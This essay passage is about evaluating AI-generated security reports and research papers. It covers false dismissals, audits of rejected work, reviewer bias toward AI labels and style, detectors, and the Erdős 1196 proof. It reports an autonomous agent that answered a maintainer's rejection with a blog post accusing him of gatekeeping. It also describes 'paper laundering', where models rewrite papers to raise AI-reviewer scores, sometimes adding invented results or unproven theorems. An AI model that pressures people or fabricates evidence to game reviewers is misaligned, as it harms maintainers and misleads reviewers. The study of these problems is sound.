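| Before the slop | About 1 in 6 | +0.33 hours |
| First half of 2025 | About 5% | −0.74 hours |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 30 | −0.74 to −0.89 hours |
| Spring 2026 | 15–16% | +0.18 to +0.27 hours |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 5 of 45 | −0.18 hours |

The last row comes from an Anthropic service that scans open-source programs for security flaws. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

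This batch falls below break-even if only confirmed vulnerabilities count, but 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. If fixing an ordinary bug is worth one hour (another invented value), the gain per check rises from −0.18 to +0.70 hours. The team had also begun to define vulnerabilities more strictly, which lowers the confirmed share even if the reports are as good as before. Part of the drop from 15% to 11% may therefore be unrelated to the scanner.

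Other AI scans in 2026 had similar results. Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May, and the curl team agreed with one. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues in a week. The team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the time of *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026). These lists exaggerate severity but can still be useful. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the reward program had paid for between 2019 and mid-2025.

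One of those 81 also shows that V is hard to estimate from past cases. When a few finds are worth far more than the rest, an average over a period without any of them is too low. In the spring, Stenberg wrote that all recent vulnerabilities had been low or medium in severity, so a reviewer could reasonably have assumed that a missed report would do little harm. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a high-severity flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg considers a successful attack very difficult and a crash much more likely, but the team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release up by two weeks.

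### Filters built on last year's reports

When sloppy AI-written reports were at their peak, Stenberg could list their signs: excessive politeness, perfect English, a title in title case, and far too much text, with bullet points in every paragraph. A maintainer who rejected every report matching this list in the summer of 2025 would have thrown out about a fifth of the reports and probably very few real vulnerabilities.

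By the following spring, almost every report sounded like AI, so the same filter would have rejected nearly all of them. With 30 reports a month and 15.5% of them real, curl would have dismissed four or five real vulnerabilities a month. The maintainer would have had no warning, because the filter would still have been catching reports that sounded like AI, as it was designed to do.

Filtering by origin would have failed even earlier. In December 2025, while curl was still receiving a lot of slop, AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities it was about to announce. At that point, a report could come from AI without reading like chatbot prose. Stenberg says dealing with the Big Sleep team felt very human. A filter for chatbot prose might have let that team's report through, but a ban on AI would have rejected it. Some opponents of AI still urge Stenberg to ignore such reports. He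 replies that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it leaves users exposed.

The checking rule can go wrong in the same way as a filter. A maintainer who entered the 2025 base rate in March 2026 would have calculated a loss of 0.74 hours per report and stopped checking. Because the estimate of p comes from checking, the maintainer would then have no way to find out that p had tripled, and the old estimate could stay in place for years.

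The remedy is to keep checking a few reports at random even when, under the rule, they aren't worth checking. With the invented values, 20 such checks at a base rate of 5% lose about 15 hours. If the rate has risen to 15.5%, the maintainer recovers those hours over about 65 further checks, or two months at curl's 2026 volume. Several samples in a row would reveal the change, but a single sample of 20 can mislead because it would contain, on average, one real vulnerability at the old rate and three at the new one.

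### Why false dismissals are hard to count

To count false dismissals, someone has to check work that a reviewer has already decided isn't worth checking. The rejection figures that venues publish can't replace that check. For example, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would desk-reject 178 submissions to its track for position papers, or 18.4% of the total, under its policy on AI use. It asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. The organizers ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives, where a false positive meant a paper wrongly identified as AI work. An AI-generated paper can still make a good argument, and the figures don't show how many of the 178 did.

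A dispute over code in February 2026 centered on a similar distinction. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python graphing library matplotlib, closed a change that an autonomous AI agent had proposed to make the library slightly faster. He closed it because the project had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent responded by publishing a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping.

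Shambaugh's reason had nothing to do with whether the code worked. To decide whether this was a false dismissal, someone would have to measure the speedup and then judge whether it was worth having. That judgment is difficult because projects reserve easy tasks for new contributors to learn from, and a correct patch from an agent uses up the task without training anyone. In the checking rule, this is a disagreement about V, which a benchmark could not have settled.

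Appeals reveal a few mistakes, but only when the rejected person persists. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it compared website names with security certificates, but declined to call it a vulnerability because an attack would need several very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and after more than four months MITRE upheld the rejection. This was the first appeal against curl since the project gained the right to number its own vulnerabilities a few years ago. One appeal is too few to estimate an error rate, and people who submit a report in passing probably don't appeal.

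The absence of complaints is no better evidence. In July 2026, the exhausted curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg later said the break had gone fine, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained an edge. The team can't tell from such a month whether anything important went unreported.

Repeated reports may be a better signal. According to Elektroniktidningen, a project can now receive reports of the same flaw several days running, and Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen this happen. If several strangers independently report something that a project has rejected, it is worth checking again, though their tools could share the same mistake. Repetition also reduces the harm from a false dismissal, since another report may arrive within days, but attackers can find the same flaw just as quickly.

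### The TMLR interviews

TMLR, a machine learning journal, tried questioning authors about their papers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that the journal used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days, but by June 2026 it received that many every 19 days. The journal selected ten papers that were headed for desk rejection and offered to discuss them with their authors. Seven authors met with the journal. Only one could answer every question, and that author's paper had a major error.

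This is mildly reassuring for an editor worried about false dismissals, because ten papers looked bad enough to reject and a closer look gave no reason to change that judgment for any of them. The result also suggests that many of the authors didn't understand their own papers, which matters to a journal that expects authors to answer reviewers and correct mistakes.

But the interviews tested the authors. A correct AI-written proof is still correct even if the person who submitted it can't explain the second lemma. Only one of the ten papers is known to have failed because of something in the paper. For the six whose authors met with the journal and couldn't answer everything, the incomplete answers make the paper less likely to be sound but don't settle the question. The three authors who didn't meet may have had something to hide or may have been busy.

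Even a perfect check of all ten papers would leave a lot of room for error. If a share r of all papers headed for desk rejection were sound, the chance that ten random ones would include no sound paper is

(1 − r)¹⁰

The chance that all ten papers fail drops to 5% when r, the share of desk rejections that are wrong, is about 26%. Ten failures out of ten are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a journal that is wrong in a quarter of its desk rejections. With seven papers the limit is 35%, and with one it is 95%. The calculation also assumes a random draw, and this was an informal sample. If the editors picked the worst-looking papers, the result is even weaker evidence about the borderline ones, where false dismissals are most likely.

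### Older audits of rejected papers

Some of the best evidence about rejected work comes from medical journals, because researchers can follow a rejected manuscript to the journal that eventually publishes it. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without peer review.

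The editors' judgment was still better than chance. Desk-rejected manuscripts later received fewer citations on average than those rejected after review. But the editors were wrong about the most influential papers, where a false dismissal does the most harm. Citations are a poor measure of soundness, though, since a flawed study can attract hundreds. Authors also often revise a paper after a rejection, so the version that became famous may have been better than the one the editors saw.

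*Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which NeurIPS sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent sets of reviewers, who reached opposite decisions on 25.9% of them. Suppose each set accepted a quarter of its papers. Half of the split decisions, or about 13% of all the papers, would then be papers that the first set accepted and the second rejected, which is about half of the first set's acceptances. If both sets had picked papers at random, the second would have rejected three quarters of the papers the first accepted.

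When two sets of reviewers disagree about a paper, either at least one set was wrong or the paper was a matter of taste, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. When the organizers later followed the rejected papers, they concluded that reviewing had been good at identifying poor papers and much worse at identifying good ones. If that holds for AI-generated work, most rejections of obvious junk are safe and the errors are concentrated among papers that look middling. But the 2014 papers were written by people, and reviewers read them in full. A tired editor who has ten minutes to decide whether to send a chatbot's paper to reviewers may do worse.

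### Auditing a sample of rejects

A venue can measure its rate of false dismissals by checking a random sample of the work it rejected. Few of the steps are difficult, but skipping one can ruin the result.

1. **Keep every reject.** The list should include desk rejections and anything an automatic filter removed. Leaving out the filtered items hides the mistakes that nobody has seen.
2. **Draw the sample with a random number generator before anyone rereads the work.** Editors who choose for themselves tend to pick the cases they already had doubts about. If a venue wants to know whether a particular reason for rejection is reliable, such as "sounds like AI", it needs a separate sample for that reason.
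3. **Mix in some accepted work and hide the original decisions.** A checker who knows that everything in the pile is a reject will expect to find errors. The accepted items also show how often the checkers disagree with the venue in the other direction.
4. **Check the core claim, and allow "undecided" as a verdict.** The checkers should record separately whether the claim is sound and whether it is worth having. If 60 checks turn up 3 sound and useful artifacts, 51 bad ones and 6 undecided, the estimate runs from 5% to 15%. Counting the undecided ones as bad would hide most of that uncertainty.
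5. **Work out what share of the good work was lost.** Suppose a venue rejected 300 submissions and accepted 50 sound ones, and the audit finds that 5% of the rejects were sound and worth having. That 5% sounds harmless, but it means about 15 false dismissals, so the venue lost 15 of 65 good submissions, or 23%.
6. **Reopen the cases that were wrong, and use the results to update p.**

The sample has to be fairly large. If the checkers find no false dismissals among 30 random rejects, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, again at the 95% level. With none in 60, the upper limit is 4.9%, and with none in 100 it is 3%. Finding 3 in 60 gives a range of roughly 1% to 14%, or 3 to 42 wrongly dismissed submissions out of 300.

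At curl's 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, 60 checks would take 90 to 720 person-hours. That is too much for an overloaded team to do at once, but five checks a month would reach 60 in a year. Outsiders could also do some of the checks. curl publishes its rejected reports, and since October 26, 2026 it has assessed minor reports in public, where anyone can object to a verdict. Outsiders would still need to draw their cases at random, because objections, like appeals, cover only the cases people choose to contest.

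## Keeping style and AI labels out of the judgment

An audit can show how many sound submissions a venue rejects, but not what the reviewers objected to. A reviewer of AI-generated work may react to prose that sounds like a chatbot, to a notice that AI wrote the text, or to a mere suspicion that it did. These influences are easy to confuse, but they often occur separately. Reviewers may suspect that a person's stiff English came from a model, or mistake a model's abstract for a professor's. The remedies also differ, since hiding an AI notice doesn't help an author whose prose annoys the reviewer.

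The desk-rejection figures from Organization Science don't separate the effect of these influences from the effect of real flaws in the papers. An experiment can isolate the influences by having people judge the same research in different words or under different labels.

### The same research in different words

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with machine learning expertise, most of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate. They took 150 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, edit each one and also write a new abstract from the rest of the paper. Half of the participants knew which version they were reading, and the other half had to guess.

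Participants correctly guessed how an abstract was written in 35 of 98 cases (36%), hardly better than the 33% expected from chance. They recognized only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts and mistook 20 for purely human work. When the same participants later saw all three versions side by side and picked a favorite, no version had a statistically significant lead.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran a larger test in which they paid 297 people with a computer science background to edit three abstracts each. Some started from the published abstract of a conference paper, others from a version that GPT-4o had written. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one and scored how well it did justice to the research. They never learned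 who had written the starting text.

When the people editing the abstracts didn't know the source either, reviewers accepted 73.0% of those that began as human text and 70.6% of those that began as AI text. With 225 abstracts in each group, a simple calculation gives a range for the true difference of about 11 points against AI text to 6 points in its favor. Even 11 points is well below the 26-point gap in desk rejections between the least and most AI-sounding abstracts at Organization Science. The comparison is loose because people had edited the abstracts these reviewers saw and all of the research was good enough to publish, but the result makes it somewhat more likely that the journal's editors were reacting to more than the wording.

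The editors found the AI text easier to read, rating it 73 out of 100 against 68 for the human text, and changed less of it. But those with doctorates changed the AI text more than the human text. Perhaps experienced researchers notice something that students miss. If so, senior reviewers might also react more strongly to AI prose than the graduate students did.

### When the reader suspects AI

Experimenters can't easily assign suspicion at random, so the evidence on its effects is weaker. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that their participants favored abstracts they believed humans had written, but their data offer little support for this. Only 10 of the 98 guesses were "AI-generated", and those ten abstracts scored about as well for clarity as the supposedly human ones. Trust did not differ significantly either. The causation could also be reversed, since enjoying an abstract may lead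 a reader to conclude that a person wrote it.

One participant complained of "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human-written abstract and blamed a language model. Another praised a fully AI-written abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher. A third thought at first that a non-native speaker of English had written a human abstract, then decided that its structure suggested a model had written it. People who used no AI can also be suspected in this way, probably most often those who write in a second language.

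Participants who had to guess the source spent part of their effort looking for signs of a chatbot, while those who knew it more often asked whether the abstract gave numbers and evidence. A model did most of the sorting of these comments, and one researcher checked samples, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, hiding a paper's origin may lead reviewers to spend effort trying to work it out.

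Akpinar and colleagues also summarize a study by Hadan and others of reviewers of human-computer interaction papers. The reviewers couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved AI, but they found a submission less credible when they suspected AI use. The study is closer to real reviewing, though the same difficulty about cause and effect may apply.

### When the reader knows

Labels are easier to study because researchers can attach them at random. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues did this with 261 Japanese crowdworkers, who were general readers, not expert reviewers. Each read four short texts, such as an apology letter or an essay disputing a scientific theory, and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, and asked for new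 ratings. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers had made up the percentages.

Readers rated the author lower as the announced share of AI-written text rose. The decline was about half as steep for competence as for trustworthiness (coefficients of −1.8 and −3.2 on scales of the same length), and readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving. Some readers told that the share was 0% praised the author's intelligence and sincerity, although a model had written every sentence.

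These ratings concern the author's character and ability, not whether a claim is true. Repeating the questions right after the announcement may also have encouraged people to change their answers. But other experiments had similar results. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which admitting to AI use consistently lowered trust in people and organizations. They also cite one by Rae in which an AI label didn't reduce readers' trust in the text but did lower their opinion of its creator's qualifications. Hazra and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators of German theses preferred texts labeled "human" to identical ones labeled "AI", even when the label was false.

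In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 55% of the machine learning experts who knew the source chose the AI-edited abstract as their favorite. On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust in AI-edited abstracts was 0.28 without a label and 0.83 with one. For human abstracts it was 0.38 and 0.78, and for fully AI-written ones 0.51 and 0.54. Akpinar and colleagues read this as a sign that openness itself builds trust. That fits the results for AI-edited and human abstracts, but the label barely changed trust in fully AI-written ones.

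All 69 participants used language models themselves, which may explain their tolerance. The label also applied only to the writing of the abstract, and human researchers were responsible for every paper. Readers could react very differently to a label attributing the research itself to a model.

None of these experiments randomly assigned AI labels to full papers and measured how the labels affected expert reviews. The closest evidence is an older study of a different kind of label. In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 junior reviewers, mostly students at leading US universities, each reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine learning papers. About half of the copies had a note in a first-page checklist that NeurIPS had rejected the paper, but the copies were otherwise the same.

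Reviewers who saw that line scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they scored quality 0.46 points lower and clarity 0.44 points lower. They also scored originality 0.21 points lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A past rejection is normally some evidence of a paper's quality, so a reviewer can reasonably lower their expectations before reading. But these reviewers had the whole paper, and a complete check should have made the line about the rejection almost irrelevant. The lower clarity scores are especially hard to defend, because a reviewer can tell whether a page is clear without another committee's opinion.

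Shifts of this size can decide whether a paper is accepted. At ICML 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as those with 2.33, as Stelmakh and colleagues point out. One of three reviewers scoring a paper one point lower is enough to make that difference. Stelmakh and colleagues also warn against assuming that senior reviewers would react the same way.

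### AI reviewers often prefer AI text

Language models now review papers as well as write them, and they often have the opposite bias, favoring AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write papers from the keywords of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. A DeepSeek model then reviewed both groups. The AI paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper in 26%. With an acceptance threshold of 6 out of 10, the AI reviewer accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones.

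The system that wrote the AI papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. No AI paper had real evidence for its core claim, so every one of those acceptances was false. A human reader might have missed this too, since it wasn't disclosed in the papers.

Li and colleagues also asked people to judge the 15 pairs with the largest score differences. The judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and selecting the widest gaps tends to select the AI reviewer's worst mistakes, so the disagreement over typical pairs may be smaller.

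These papers differed in content as well as style. To isolate style, Li and colleagues had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as large a difference as the 0.28-point gap between the AI and human papers in the main comparison. The increase also fits the frozen AI rater's steady preference for long words at ICLR.

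The AI reviewer also tended to give lower scores to human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, typically papers about risks, bias or attacks. After five rounds of revision, it still rejected 5% of the human papers, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024. The reviewer seems to penalize critical subject matter, and copyediting would not fix that.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how easily an author could exploit such preferences. They gave a model a paper's source and an AI review of it, then had the model rewrite the paper to get a higher score. Nobody checked the result or ran new experiments. They call this *paper laundering*, and it costs about $0.25 per paper.

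The team had two models rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026 under four sets of instructions and three models review the results, for a total of 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

Many of the edits were cosmetic. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It also added 34 emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. Baumann and colleagues also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes in those papers were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions.

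Some of the edits changed more than style. One paper gained a section of invented accuracy figures for experiments that nobody had run, and another gained a theorem without a proof. The 0.45-point gain therefore doesn't measure style alone, and part of it may come from AI reviewers believing false evidence, which is worse than a taste for certain words. Li and colleagues' polishing test measures style more cleanly, though it depends on the model having followed instructions not to change the content.

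Baumann and colleagues also compared the scores of different kinds of reviewers for the same paper:

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| Two human reviewers, all of ICLR 2026 | 0.18 |
| Two human reviewers, the 60 papers | 0.14 |
| An AI and a human reviewer, the 60 papers | 0.15 |
| Two different AI reviewers, the 60 papers | 0.49 |

On these papers, an AI reviewer agreed with a human about as well as a second human did, even though the correlation was only 0.15. Li and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.50, for their own AI reviewer, but they tested it only on papers that had done clearly well or badly at ICLR, where agreement is easier.

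Average human scores predict ICLR's decisions better than average AI scores do. If one picks an accepted and a rejected ICLR paper at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This comparison measures only how well the scores predict ICLR's decisions, and it favors the human scores because the people who made those decisions had read the human reviews.

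The high agreement between AI reviewers is a bigger concern. When three people review a paper, their separate quirks partly cancel out. But if three models all prefer confident abstracts, averaging their scores won't remove that bias. AI reviewers' reaction to style is a separate question from how well they find actual errors.

### What an AI-text detector can establish

A venue might try to avoid all this by running submissions through a detector. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on peer reviews. They took reviews that people had written before 2018 and had language models polish them or write new ones. The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did best. The table shows how often each gave the verdict "AI", rather than "mixed" or "human", on the harder test set with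 newer models.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished the language | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and basic instructions | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Both detectors are good at recognizing text that a model wrote alone. They are less reliable when a person wrote the text and a model corrected the English. The error rate also depends on which model made the corrections. For Pangram, it ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a Qwen model.

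Even a 3% error rate on polished text can matter if many people polish their text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 reviews include 100 written by AI alone, 600 that people wrote and then polished, and 300 that people wrote without help. At Pangram's rates, the detector would flag 97 of the AI reviews, 19 of the polished ones and none of the unaided ones. About one in six flagged reviews would then be by someone who wrote their own review.

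These rates don't apply directly to papers, because a detector splits a long document into *windows*, short stretches of text that it scores separately. Most of the test reviews fit into a single window, whereas a paper has dozens. For its desk rejections of position papers, NeurIPS looked at the share of each paper's windows that Pangram had flagged. If 3% of windows were wrongly flagged and the errors were independent, the chance of 25 or more errors in a paper with 50 windows would be practically zero. But the errors are probably not independent, since an author whose style resembles a chatbot's on one page probably writes the same way throughout the paper. Saha and colleagues say that they can't determine from their data how strong this effect is.

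The third row of the table matters most for judging merit. In those reviews, a person supplied the main points and a model wrote the sentences, and Pangram still labeled nearly all of them "AI". The label was accurate for the wording, but a detector can't determine where the ideas came from or whether they are right.

A positive result from an AI detector can still change what a reviewer does next. A paper that a model wrote alone may well deserve an early request for the raw data, because Li and colleagues' invented results looked convincing to an AI reviewer. The response to that request would be much better evidence about the paper than the detector result.

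### Hiding the origin

The simplest way to keep a label from biasing reviewers is to hide it. WSDM, a conference on web research, began hiding authors' names after an experiment showed that its reviewers favored famous authors and institutions. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organizers could withhold a paper's past rejections until reviewers have formed a first opinion.

An AI disclosure could work the same way. Authors would tell the editor how they used AI, and reviewers would see this only after recording their verdict on the core claim. The disclosure would still be available for decisions where it matters, such as whom to ask for data. None of the experiments above tested this. One weakness is that hiding the label doesn't change the style, so reviewers may look for clues, as Akpinar and colleagues' participants did.

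A venue could reduce guessing about AI use by telling all reviewers to assume that every author had AI help with the writing. This assumption is close to true in many fields and doesn't single anyone out, though reviewers might still look for clues.

### Scoring soundness first

Many review forms already have separate boxes for soundness and clarity, but the resubmission trial suggests that a reviewer's bad impression can still affect every score. The trial's form had separate boxes too, and the label lowered both scores.

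It may help to have reviewers judge the core claim before they comment on the writing, so that they have to look for the evidence before they record their irritation with the style. This is a reasonable precaution, but there is little direct evidence for it, since none of these experiments varied the order of the questions. Requiring a reason that someone else can check, such as "Lemma 3 fails when n = 2" rather than "the analysis feels generic", should help more.

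Some venues also ban certain reasons for rejecting a paper. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, tells reviewers not to reject a paper for language errors if its writing is clear enough to follow. Authors and editors can cite this rule when a review consists of complaints about English. It is less useful when a reviewer dislikes the prose but writes "limited novelty" instead. Such a rule must also let reviewers reject papers that are impossible to follow, because they can't identify the claims they need to check.

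### Giving everything the same style

*Style normalization* means rewriting all submissions in one format and tone before anyone judges them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used it in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a comparison of research ideas from a language model and from human experts. They had a model rewrite every idea in the same style without changing its content, and one of them checked the human ideas to confirm this. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

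The expert reviewers in that study rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. The normalization makes it hard to attribute this to polished prose or prejudice against chatbots. But the reviewers were judging proposals that no one had tried yet, so their novelty ratings don't show which ideas would work.

Short proposals are also much easier to normalize than finished papers. A proposal has no proofs or results tables that a rewrite could damage, and a person can compare the two versions in minutes. Rewriting a 30-page paper risks changing its content. Saha and colleagues noticed that models sometimes add new points to a review when they should only polish it. This happened more often when the model also had the paper, when the instructions didn't explicitly tell it to preserve the content, or when the word limit was longer than the draft. A venue can avoid all three conditions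 and discard any rewrite that is much longer than the original. Saha and colleagues set the limit at 1.25 times the original length.

A faithful rewrite can still hide things that a reviewer needs to see. A model tidying up a caption might delete the note that the results are placeholders, which is the best evidence against the paper. It might also write a smooth transition over a missing step in a proof. Changes to hedging and emphasis, which were large in the laundered papers, can also alter the strength of a claim. For example, "improves accuracy" is a stronger claim than "may improve accuracy".

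For this reason, reviewers need both versions. They can use the normalized one to decide whether the core claim would matter if true, and the original to check whether it is true. The author should confirm that the rewritten claim is the one they meant to make. Normalization may also raise all the scores together if an AI reviewer scores the rewriting model's style more highly, and a fixed threshold such as 6 out of 10 will then let in more papers.

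A venue can find out whether normalization changes its own reviewers' verdicts by giving half of them the original version of each paper and half the normalized one. The test has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% level, each version needs about

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

reviews, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 2 points, detecting a half-point difference takes about 256 reviews of each version. A large conference collects that many in a single subfield, but a small journal might need several years.

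## Finding the core claim in a badly written submission

After setting aside the style and the AI label, a reviewer still has to work out what the submission claims. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Tao, 2026) divides problem solving into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means turning it into a coherent explanation that connects it to earlier work. AI tools have made the first two very fast in some cases, but digestion is still slow and needs an expert. A reviewer of a badly written submission has to do some of the digesting first, because they need to identify the claim before they can verify it.

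### From the text to a list of steps

1. Write the core claim as one sentence that someone could check. "A novel framework for robust reasoning" won't do, because no result could contradict it. "Method M solves 78% of test T, against 71% for the best earlier method" will. For a theorem, the sentence needs every condition, since a result about odd numbers is a different result from one about all numbers.
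2. List the steps or evidence that the claim depends on, with the page or line where each one appears. In a security report, these might be the affected version, the input that triggers the bug and the harm that follows.
3. Attach each defect to the item on the list that it touches. Many defects, such as padding, touch none of them.
4. Ask of each defect whether the claim survives once the defect is removed or corrected.
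5. Mark everything on the list that the reviewer had to supply.

If the sentence contains the word "first", the list should also include the earlier literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning 2025, the hobbyist Kevin Barreto posted what he and fellow hobbyist Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an open problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977, so the claim to be first was wrong whether or not the proof was correct.

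The fourth step, the *survival test*, checks whether a defect is load-bearing, meaning that the core claim fails once the defect is corrected. A theorem may still hold after a sign error is fixed, but a later line may work only with the wrong sign, so the reviewer has to follow the correction through to the end. Sometimes the claim survives only in a weaker form, such as for even numbers alone. The reviewer should then rewrite the sentence from the first step and start again, because the weaker claim may not be worth having.

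A reviewer who considers each defect separately can miss that a claim has failed. Suppose a paper supports its claim with a simulation and a proof, and both are broken. If the reviewer discounts only one, the other still seems to support the claim. The reviewer has to discount both at once to see that the claim has no support.

### Erdős problem 1196

In April 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, a problem that Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966. Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics. The model took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price says he can't verify such solutions. He sent this one to Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted experts.

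The problem is about *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. The set {2, 5, 9, 21} is an example. The *Erdős sum* of a primitive set A is

f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in A,

where log is the natural logarithm. For {2, 5, 9, 21} it is about 0.91. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a larger sum than the prime numbers, whose sum is about 1.64.

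Problem 1196 concerns sets in which every number is at least some large number x. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that the largest possible sum falls toward 1 as x grows. Lichtman had also tried to prove this, but his best upper bound was about 1.399.

The core claim of the ChatGPT proof is that there is a constant C such that every primitive set A whose members are all at least x has f(A) ≤ 1 + C/log x. Since C/log x shrinks to zero as x grows, the conjecture follows.

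*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, 2026) gives several proofs of this. One of them treats the numbers as a network of channels in which water always runs from a number to one of its divisors. Each number n passes on 1/(n log n) units of water, the same amount that n contributes to the Erdős sum. Water that has passed through one member of a primitive set can never reach another, because no member divides another. Adding up the water at every member therefore counts none of it twice, so the sum can't be much larger than the total amount that runs down past x.

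For this to work, each number has to receive about as much water as it passes on. The proof achieves this with the *von Mangoldt function* Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a single prime p, and zero otherwise. The sum of Λ(q) over all the divisors q of n is log n. Each n can therefore send the share Λ(q)/log n of its water to n/q, and the shares add up to 1.

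For example, the divisors of 12 that count are 2, 3 and 4. Since 4 is a power of 2, Λ(4) is log 2, and the total is log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. So 28% of the water at 12 flows to 6, 44% to 4 and 28% to 3.

The claim-and-dependency list for the proof is short:

| Step | What it rests on | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The shares leaving each number add up to 1 | Every number has one prime factorization | Water would appear or vanish |
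| Each number receives about 1/(n log n) units | A classical estimate for sums over primes | The limit could be larger than 1 |
| No water passes through two members of the set | The definition of a primitive set | The sum could count water twice |
| About 1 unit in total runs down past x | The same estimate for primes | The limit would not be 1 |

Earlier work implicitly used a simpler rule that always divides by the largest prime factor, so all the water from 12 would go to 4. Tao explains that this rule favors numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, so the flow doesn't match 1/(n log n). The basic form of the older method gives a limit of about 1.78. Changing the rule for dividing the water removes the excess.

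### What was poor about the proof, and what was new

Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it was trying to say (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*). But he also called the argument a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, Physics World, 2026). His criticism was about the explanation, so it doesn't contradict his praise for the argument.

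In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, a page on the website that catalogs these problems, Tao complained that AI-generated proofs, including this one, dwell on routine parts and don't stress the most original ones. Neither his complaint nor Lichtman's is about a false step, so the claim passes the survival test. But the defect makes the proof harder to judge, because the choice of weights is the reason to read it, and a reviewer who reads only the longest passages could easily miss that choice.

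The model's account of its own reasoning didn't help either. The summary Price shared doesn't mention the von Mangoldt function. Someone then asked the model where the idea had come from, and Tao found its answer inconclusive on the most critical points. Reviewers should therefore build the dependency list from the proof itself.

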